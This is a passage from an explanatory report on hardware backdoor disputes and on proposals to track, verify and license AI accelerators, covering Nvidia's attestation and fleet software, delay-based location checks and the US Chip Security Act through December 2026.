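Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail, and US and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test its boards, which found no malicious chips. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, although thousands of companies owned Supermicro servers and any of them could have gained wide recognition by finding one. The NSA's implants show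 that the attack was technically possible, but there is little reason to believe it happened as Bloomberg described.

In October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group close to the government, called for a review of Intel's products. It complained of frequent flaws and unreliable processors, and accused Intel of building backdoors into nearly all its processors since 2008, referring to the Management Engine. The flaws were real, but the association offered no new evidence that anyone had built in secret access. Intel said it would discuss the matter with the Chinese authorities.

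The association could not order a review, but Intel had good reason to take the accusation seriously. China provided more than a quarter of Intel's revenue, and a Chinese regulator had barred another American chipmaker, Micron, from important infrastructure projects the year before. The accusation came while the US was tightening limits on advanced chip sales to China, so it may have been partly a bargaining move. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about backdoors in its AI chips.

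### Inverters, buses and fighter jets

Recent disputes are more often about disabling equipment than eavesdropping. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented radios in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Inverters normally have a connection for updates, which careful operators protect with a firewall. A hidden radio would let someone bypass the firewall, and switching off many inverters at once could destabilise the grid. But the report relied on two unnamed people, who did not say which companies had made the inverters or how many had radios.

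There was already better evidence that a manufacturer could disable inverters remotely. In November 2024, some inverters in the US and elsewhere stopped working during a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and its American distributor, and their owners lost their power supply.

In 2025, Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older Dutch bus inside a mine, where outside signals could not interfere with the results. Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls through the mobile connection it used for updates and diagnosis, so it could in theory stop the bus. The Dutch bus could not receive updates remotely. Ruter found no sign of misuse but said it would set stricter security requirements when buying buses.

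American allies have started to ask similar questions about American weapons. In March 2025 the US stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and some European politicians wondered whether it could also disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold them. The Pentagon's F-35 office said that the aircraft had no kill switch, and nobody has publicly shown that it does. Even without one, the US could make the jets gradually less useful by withholding the software updates, data on enemy defences and spare parts they need. In February 2026 a Dutch defence minister, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that owners might be able to break into the F-35's software as people do with a phone, but he gave no details, and spare parts would be harder to replace than software.

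### Inspecting code and replacing suppliers

Britain made the most serious attempt to restore trust in a foreign supplier. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its source code and equipment under British government supervision. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to British networks. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

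The inspectors also had trouble showing that the source code they had read matched the software running in the networks. Huawei's process for compiling source code was so untidy that compiling the same code again did not reliably produce an identical program. This limited the usefulness of the inspections, because the delivered software could contain a backdoor that was absent from the code they inspected.

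The centre was good at finding mistakes and probably made British operators safer, but it did not prevent Britain's 2020 decision against Huawei. That decision followed American sanctions that cut the company off from its usual chip suppliers, and British officials said they could no longer be confident in products built with replacement chips.

American companies made similar offers. Microsoft opened a centre in Beijing in 2016 where officials could examine its source code. The centre may have helped Microsoft keep selling Windows in China for a while, but in December 2023 China published lists of approved processors and operating systems for government computers that contained only Chinese products. Officials can learn what is in one version of a program by inspecting it, but they still have no guarantee that updates will continue during a political dispute.

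Replacing foreign suppliers deals with that risk more directly, but it is slow and expensive. In 2020 the US Congress provided $1.9 billion to help small telephone companies remove equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. The companies needed almost $5 billion, and Congress did not provide the rest until December 2024. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks, because many member states had not acted on its earlier advice.

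China has been trying to replace its foreign equipment for longer and still depends on foreign processors. Customers there accounted for 29 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2024, although some of those chips went into computers that China exported. A government that succeeds makes interdiction harder, because foreign agencies have fewer chances to open a router that never crosses a border. The people who use the router still have to trust their own government, which is what Americans objected to with the Clipper chip.

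## Identity, location and disabling features for AI accelerators

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, already contain many of the features that caused disputes in PCs. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have permanent identity keys, firmware that only Nvidia can sign, and small management processors. Nvidia promotes these features as a way to protect its customers' data. Researchers and legislators now want to use the features to find smuggled chips, and some researchers have proposed adding hardware that would stop a chip from working without permission.

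### Keys and processors inside the GPU

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines Nvidia's H100. The manufacturer burns a unique private key into each chip's fuses, and only one of the chip's security processors can read it. Another processor checks Nvidia's signature on important firmware before running it. The H100 can also produce attestation reports, much as a TPM does for a PC.

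These features support confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is working on it. Suppose a hospital rents a GPU to analyse patient records and does not want the cloud company to read them. Before releasing the records, the hospital's software checks the attestation report to confirm that it has reached a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that some newer Blackwell systems can protect up to eight connected GPUs this way. That is enough to run many models, but companies train the largest ones on many thousands of chips.

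In this example, attestation helps a customer who does not trust the computer's owner. An export inspector does not trust the owner either, so the same key is useful to both.

Owners can inspect very little of this. Most of the firmware is secret, and Gu and colleagues had to infer what the processors did by intercepting their communication with Nvidia's software. The processor described as handling attestation in a talk at an Nvidia conference was different from the one named in Nvidia's patents. The researchers thought the discrepancy made no difference to security, but owners who want to know what the chip can do have few better sources than such talks and patents.

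### A registry of chips

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. US officials can refuse to license a sale, but they often lose track of a chip after its first buyer resells it.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, keep a registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. Officials could pick chips from the registry at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

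A printed serial number is easy to copy. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with fake labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already been shipped. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming a chip's identity by having it sign a message while it is running, which a dummy could not do.

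### Measuring distance by delay

With an identity key, a chip can also help to show where it is. The usual proposal relies on trusted servers at known places, which researchers call landmarks, and works like this:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number, as in TPM attestation.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

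Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a landmark server to the chip and back, it had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

The true distance is normally shorter because the signal also spends time in network equipment and the chip takes time to sign. If these delays take up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for 3 milliseconds each way, along 600 kilometres of cable. Cables rarely run straight, so the chip may be only 400 kilometres away. The landmark measures only the total delay, not how much of it came from waiting or detours, so the estimate has to allow for the full 1,000 kilometres.

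Data can take large detours. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Washington think tank IAPS, gives the example of data that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, passing through Stockholm twice. The straight-line distance is about 7,500 kilometres.

The same report uses a landmark in Osaka to show when the method works. Data from a Tokyo data centre took 4.665 milliseconds to reach it, so a chip there must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. Data from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 kilometres. Shanghai is about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, but a circle with a radius of 4,848 kilometres covers all of Japan and much of China. A chip in Tokyo with a very slow connection could produce the same delay, so the result would justify an investigation but would not prove smuggling.

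Using response times to verify a chip's location is harder near borders. IAPS points out that Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia are only about 100 kilometres apart. A landmark server in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip replied within about 1 millisecond, which would require an excellent connection.

More landmarks help narrow down a chip's location because the chip must be inside all of their circles, and at least one landmark is more likely to be close to it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a limit of 79 kilometres for a GPU in a region with many landmarks, but 298 kilometres for another whose nearest landmark was farther away. An owner can try to hide a chip by delaying its replies, which enlarges the circles, but cannot make signals travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby,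 while a slow one is only weak evidence that it is somewhere else.

Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip using a fast radio link could be farther away than the fibre limit implies. A cautious regulator could use the higher speed, which would raise the limit in the 10-millisecond example to 1,500 kilometres. But IAPS found in limited tests that the regulator would then often, perhaps more than half the time, be unable to confirm the location of a chip that was where it should be.

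The system would be cheap. IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate more, at up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They note that researchers have already built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could implement such tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

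A chip can reply only when it is running and connected, so the method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It also conflicts with the security practice of keeping some data centres off the internet. A registry would show officials which chips should have replied by now, though they would still have to find out why a chip had not.

### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a program that reports each GPU's power use, temperature, workload, settings and errors to an online service run by Nvidia. The customer can then look for overheating or failing chips on a dashboard. Nvidia said the software could only read this information and not change how a GPU worked. It added that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

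The announcement presented the software as a maintenance tool and did not mention smuggling. But The Decoder, citing a Reuters report, described an option that would estimate which country a chip was in by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers. The option would be available first on Blackwell chips.

Nvidia later released the software for free as Fleet Intelligence. It can run a daily attestation check to confirm that each GPU is genuine and has approved firmware, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all users to help predict failures.

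Customers can check some of Nvidia's assurances. The monitoring program's source code is public, and they can save a sample of its output to see what it sends. They are in a much better position than PC owners with Intel's Management Engine. But they cannot inspect the GPU's closed firmware in the same way, so they have to trust Nvidia's claim that the chip contains no kill switch.

At the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the software, which had been optional. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software will verify the chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) also reports the requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast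 Asia* reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia have to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A neocloud could still refuse, but few could do without Nvidia as a supplier. So software that mainly served the chips' owners now also lets a government check on them.

### Licences that expire

Researchers have also proposed chips that work only while they have a valid operating licence. This is a small signed file, unrelated to the export licence that a company gets from the government. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the main parts, which would work together like this:

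1. The licence provider, perhaps a government or the manufacturer, signs a licence that names one chip and gives it an allowance of work.
2. The chip checks the signature and makes sure that the licence is meant for it and is newer than the last one it used.
3. A meter in the chip counts the work done. It might count clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a processor operates.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new licence.

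For example, a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second uses about 3.9 quadrillion cycles in 30 days of continuous work. A provider that wanted monthly renewals would set the allowance at that number.

AI operating licences would resemble Intel On Demand, which already lets customers buy licences that unlock extra functions in some processors. But they would control the chip's main function. Under one proposal, a GPU without a valid licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

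The circuits need not take up much room. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the roughly 80 billion transistors in an H100, or 0.5 per cent. Time is a bigger obstacle, because new hardware takes years to design and the millions of accelerators already sold would not have the circuits.

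Unlike a chip that keeps working until it receives a disabling command, a chip with an expiring licence stops if a new licence fails to arrive, even if the cause is an outage or a commercial dispute unrelated to smuggling.

### What each feature reveals and controls

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how soon engineers could make them work, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table shows those ratings alongside what each feature reveals and controls, ordered roughly from least to most power over the chip.

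| Feature | What others learn | Power over the chip | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who owns which chip and where it should be | None | Near-term |
| Location by delay | How far the chip could be from a landmark | None | Near-term in software |
| Fleet monitoring | Inventory, workload, faults and firmware | None through the software | Not rated, but already in use |
| Attestation | Which chip and firmware are running | A service can refuse to work with it | Near-term using existing features |
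| Expiring licence | Possibly how much work the chip has done | The chip slows or stops without renewal | Needs research |
| Remote disable by command | Nothing, necessarily | Someone can stop the chip at any time | Needs research, and politically speculative |

Nvidia can use fleet monitoring software to see how heavily a company uses its chips, which a competitor would like to know, but it cannot use the software to stop them. A disabling command could shut down the company's business, even though it might reveal nothing about the company. Companies worried about trade secrets therefore have reason to object to monitoring, while governments worried about foreign control have reason to object to disabling commands.

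The ratings also suggest that location checks will arrive well before a reliable way to disable chips remotely. A weak form of remote disabling could come sooner, since Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining showed that firmware and drivers can slow a chip. But miners eventually got around that limit, and Ansari is assessing which controls would work against people determined to bypass them.

### Finding a chip and stopping it

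A location check gives an official information but leaves the chip running, even if its owner refuses to answer. The official must then decide whether to write to the owner, send an inspector or ask Nvidia to stop selling to the company. A remote disable acts on the chip directly, and nobody needs to know where the chip is to use it.

Both sides of the public debate have blurred this difference. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that critics compared location verification to the Clipper chip, while supporters compared it to iPhone features, including the remote anti-theft lock. The Clipper comparison is misleading because that chip gave investigators access to the content of calls, whereas a location reply does not reveal what a GPU is computing. The iPhone comparison does little to reassure someone who fears a kill switch, because the anti-theft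 lock is itself a way to disable a device remotely.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the location bill in Congress, says that the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That passage alone would not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch voluntarily.

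The fear that location verification could lead to disabling features is reasonable, because researchers have proposed combining them. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot verify its location. AI Frontiers treats this as a separate step that might need more extensive changes to the chips. Region locking would also make errors much more serious. A slow network in Tokyo could shut down a data centre, whereas under a reporting system it might lead to a few questions from an inspector.

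### Safeguards against misuse

The simplest safeguard is to collect little data. A location reply needs only a signed random number, and the result can be as vague as "within 1,000 kilometres of Osaka". IAPS argues that owners would be making a checkable claim about their chips, not submitting to surveillance. That is true of a single voluntary reply, but regular compulsory replies linked to a registry would show when a company moved its chips. Nvidia's public source code and read-only monitoring program are existing safeguards, although Nvidia could change the program later.

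Open designs could address distrust of the hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using OpenTitan and Caliptra, two existing open-source designs for security chips, as a basis for a proposed processor that would check or enforce rules on AI chips. They warn that even a public design could contain a subtle deliberate flaw, so suspicious governments might insist on designing parts of the processor together and justifying every choice.

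A buyer also needs to know that the factory followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose international oversight of production, including detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. No international body does this for AI chips today. No current or proposed protection is guaranteed to withstand a well-equipped attacker who has physical possession of the chip.

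Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two security processors, one from each rival bloc, if countries cannot agree on one design. The device would lock if the processors' outputs did not match, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to control it. But either bloc could stop the chip by making its own processor produce a different output.

Other proposals would divide the power to disable chips among several governments. A related idea would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically, which Ansari rates as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. The voting rule would matter as much as the technology. Each government could protect its own companies if disabling a chip required unanimous agreement, but if every new operating licence needed all the governments' approval, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing to sign.

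## Reactions to AI chip tracking, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where advanced AI chips are after they leave the United States. China's internet regulator soon cited American tracking proposals when it questioned Nvidia about backdoors. Nvidia published a statement against kill switches, and the chip industry lobbied against the bill. Congress softened the bill, which was close to becoming law by early December 2026. By then, Nvidia had announced that it would require some customers to use its tracking software.

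### How the bill changed

The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have had to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the bill did not specify how manufacturers should track their chips, though the most popular proposal was to time how long a chip took to reply to servers at known locations. The bill required only a study of further mechanisms, but these included ways to change how illegally acquired chips worked, which gave people who feared a kill switch a reason to worry.

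In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a milder version of the Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that protects exported chips and reliably shows whether anyone has diverted them illegally. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition expressly includes periodic inspections or inventories where the chips are supposed to be.

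The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes another option, in which a company headquartered in the US, or its subsidiary, certifies that it still has secure control of the chips. The strictest option, according to Newsroom America, is a location signal that a GPU sends when it comes online. Commerce would decide which to require. An American cloud company might only have to certify that its chips were still in its Tokyo data centre. A data centre without an internet connection could admit inspectors instead.

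| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence bill, as reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | Location verification | A mechanism that reveals illegal diversion | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | Text not yet published |
| Could inspections be enough? | No | Yes, if Commerce agrees | Apparently |

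The clause saying that the act does not require a kill switch would stop Commerce from using the act to order one. It would not limit Commerce's powers under other laws or prevent Congress from passing a stricter law.

Rehman, a blogger without legal training, thinks the committee's version is too weak because "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move or borrow servers beforehand. Commerce could still choose surprise inspections, which the wording does not rule out. Rehman also points out that the deadlines are maximums, so the department could act sooner.

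### Beijing's questions and Nvidia's answer

The H20 is a slower AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and said in July that sales could resume. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and provide documents.

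The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a remote shutdown function. A proposal for future chips is weak evidence about chips already on sale, but the regulator had some reason to ask, because a buyer cannot inspect most of a GPU's firmware.

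Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and on 5 August published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that any built-in way to disable a GPU would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The statement reassured Chinese buyers about existing chips and warned American politicians not to demand changes to future ones.

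Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys the US government would have held. Nvidia said researchers had found flaws that could have let malicious parties tamper with the system's software. That description is misleading about the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994. It let the chip's users evade wiretaps but did not help outsiders attack them. Nvidia's claim that the government's access had undermined buyers' confidence is better supported.

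A location check also needs no database of secret keys, the part of the Clipper scheme that most attracted spies. The server needs only a chip's public key to check the chip's reply. A thief who stole a list of public keys could not use it to read anyone's data or impersonate a chip.

Nvidia's statement did not discuss location verification directly. Transformer points out that verifying a chip's location by timing its replies requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the bill did not require them either. Nvidia did reject the comparison with features for finding a lost phone, arguing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". That distinction allowed for the monitoring software Nvidia announced in December 2025, which was optional at the time, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*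 stressed. The software fits the distinction less well now that Nvidia plans to make it compulsory for AI cloud companies outside the US.

On 13 August 2025, about a week after Nvidia's statement, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips. Some trackers were in the packaging and others inside the servers. Investigators used the trackers to build cases against smugglers. They had used trackers in other export cases for decades.

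These trackers were separate from the chips' own keys and firmware, so Nvidia's denial could be entirely true of a chip shipped in a box that contained one. For a foreign buyer, the episode still resembled the NSA's interception of network equipment, because in both cases an honest manufacturer could not guarantee what arrived. The trackers were much less intrusive than the NSA's implants, which gave the agency access to the buyer's network. They were also easier to defeat, and some smugglers already searched for them. A disclosed system would avoid the secrecy, and removing a tracker from the box would not affect it.

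### Whether tracking is feasible

The industry made its first organised objection in July 2025, shortly before the Chinese summons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology lobby group TechNet and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking rules. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

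The system was new, and nobody had tested it worldwide. Researchers had demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, but a test in a cooperative data centre does not show what happens when an owner tries to cheat. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the trade associations had set an impossible condition by demanding proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale" before Congress required it, while opposing the deployment that could provide that proof. This criticism is a little unfair, because a company could run a large voluntary trial first, but the associations did not commit their members to one in their letters.

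The original 180-day deadline was more reasonable than critics suggested. They said that major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risks, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary encryption key was already in its processors. If so, the change would mostly be a firmware update, which the think tank IAPS estimated could take as little as six months. That would just have met the original deadline if nothing had gone wrong, and a year leaves more room for testing.

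In June 2026, security companies that sell this kind of technology signed a letter supporting the bill. They know the technology well, but they would also gain customers if the law required it. Chipmakers had reason to oppose the bill, since they would bear the cost and might lose sales.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, described Nvidia's view differently. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had discussed the technical questions with him and, as he remembered it, said of implementing the measures, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

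Foster supports the bill and was recalling private conversations, so his account alone is not conclusive. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's later decisions are stronger evidence. When it announced the requirement for foreign cloud companies at the end of November 2026, it said the aim was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia would be unlikely to promise this if it thought the method could not work at all.

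EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's location verification software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's more cautious estimate is about 50 miles.

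Either would be precise enough to detect smuggling along the most common route. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Malaysia is well over 1,000 kilometres from China, so an error of 50 miles would not matter.

Getting smuggled chips to reply is the harder problem. Grunewald says the shell companies disappear, and a company that plans to disappear will not keep Nvidia's software running. Inspectors would notice that chips had stopped replying only if someone had registered them. Nvidia's requirement therefore works best on established cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. It shows that tracking is feasible for customers who cooperate, but it is still unclear how many smugglers tracking would catch.

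### Whether tracking makes chips less secure

A location check adds software and outside servers to a system, and either could have flaws. The harm a flaw could do depends mainly on where the software runs. A flaw in the GPU's own firmware could be serious, as those in Intel's Management Engine were. An ordinary monitoring program has less control over the chip, so its flaws would probably do less damage, but the owner can tamper with it more easily.

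The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the risk is small because the check would use the same secure channels as Nvidia's existing attestation service. It says the check would run separately from the customer's work, much as temperature monitoring does, and could not see which models or data a chip was processing. These are good arguments if the check only signs a random number and measures the delay, but they do not cover every mechanism the bill would allow, because its definition includes hardware and firmware as well as software.

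The Fund also says that the chip's owner would control the software. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose, because a smuggler who owns the chip would switch the check off, which an honest owner has no need to do. To make the check useful, Commerce or the manufacturer would have to treat a missing response as suspicious and investigate. Owners could then stop the software but not avoid the consequences, like the bank customers Seth Schoen worried about in 2003.

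On privacy, the Fund replies that companies would receive the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so officials would have no live feed. It adds that chip operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, which is more sensitive than a rough location because it could reveal when a company trains its models. That comparison is fair about the data but overlooks who receives it. A company that monitors its own chips has not agreed to report on them to the seller, let alone to a foreign government. Nvidia's software for foreign cloud companies is also meant to support US government audits, so the data would not necessarily stay with companies.

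Nvidia's warning about a "permanent flaw beyond user control" is right about a hard-wired kill switch. It is much less convincing as an objection to a location check that can be updated or removed and cannot stop the chip. A badly written check could make a GPU less secure, but location checking does not require the secret access that Nvidia criticised.

### Whether foreign buyers would leave

The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warned that tracking rules could make American chip companies "less competitive". The worry is that foreign governments would distrust chips that report to the US, and that companies in those countries would buy from Huawei or other Chinese suppliers instead. Export controls are meant to preserve America's lead in AI, so a rule that drove customers to Chinese chips would partly undermine that goal.

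Nvidia's sales in China collapsed in 2025. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter ending in April, just as the US blocked them. After the ban ended, the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, and Bloomberg reported in August that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter ending in October.

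The order of events fits the theory that fear of tracking cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but there are other explanations. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July that America wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to its technology. Beijing had also been trying for years to replace foreign processors.

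A later Chinese measure helps to separate these motives. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The guidance covered foreign chips in general. If tracking had been Beijing's main concern, officials would have had reason to distinguish chips that could report their location from those that could not. A government that wants its own chip industry has no such reason, because buying even a perfectly trustworthy American chip means one less order for a Chinese manufacturer.

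Many Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. These purchases suggest that the pressure to avoid Nvidia came more from the government than from the company's customers. However, they came before the regulator summoned Nvidia, so they do not show how buyers reacted to the regulator's warning.

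The Chinese regulator's suspicion may still have been sincere. An American proposal to track chips is a good reason not to depend on them, and officials who worry about security can support the same policy as officials who want to promote local industry. But the evidence suggests that dropping the tracking proposals would not have restored Nvidia's sales. Faisal reports that Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Another bill in the defence package would ban sales of its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Future sales to China will therefore be very weak evidence of the effect of tracking.

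Countries that can legally buy Nvidia's best chips, such as Malaysia and Singapore, would provide a fairer test, but it is too early for useful sales figures. Nvidia's location software was optional until the November 2026 announcement, which gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News. Customers there also have few alternatives for now, because Chinese chips are slower and Chinese factories cannot make enough even for China. They may accept tracking while they have to, but still prefer a chip without it once a good one is available.

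The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects tracking to increase exports. It argues that without tracking, the US has to choose between tolerating smuggling and blocking sales to whole regions, which encourages those regions to invest in Chinese technology. If officials could check where chips were, they could safely allow more sales to trusted countries. This is plausible, but the original bill only asked Commerce to recommend ways to make export controls more flexible, so foreign buyers would be certain to face tracking but might not get easier access.

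### The defence bill and Foster's licences

In November 2026, reports that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, might have links to Chinese intelligence made new limits on chip sales more likely, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The allegations did not concern whether location verification works, but they helped the bill's supporters by making it harder for members of Congress to side with Nvidia.

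On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He had not previously signalled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Her statement goes further than the reported wording, which inventory monitoring might satisfy.

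Huang appeared before Scott's committee the same day. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His admission removed one of the simplest arguments against the bill, that it addressed a problem nobody had shown to exist.

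The act was not yet law on 4 December, and the final text of the defence bill had not been published. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to it is a good way to pass something that might not pass alone. But agreed measures can still be removed or changed. In 2025 Nvidia, with support from the White House, lobbied to remove a different restriction on chip exports from that year's defence bill. The deadline, the list of permitted mechanisms and the kill-switch clause will depend on the final wording.

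Foster already wants to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. A chip without a valid licence would presumably be unable to join the network it needed, making it nearly useless for most AI work. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would not prevent this, because Congress could still require the check in a separate law.

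Some critics oppose on-chip governance altogether, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. The case for this can be made even if location replies are harmless in themselves, because once the registry, the servers and the legal duty to respond exist, adding a licence check becomes cheaper and politically easier. This is a practical concern because Foster, who co-sponsored the location bill, announced that he was planning the stricter one before Congress had passed the first. Supporters can reply that Congress would still have to vote on licences separately, and that refusing every location check would leave officials relying on paperwork and secret trackers to find smuggled chips.

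## What decided acceptance or withdrawal

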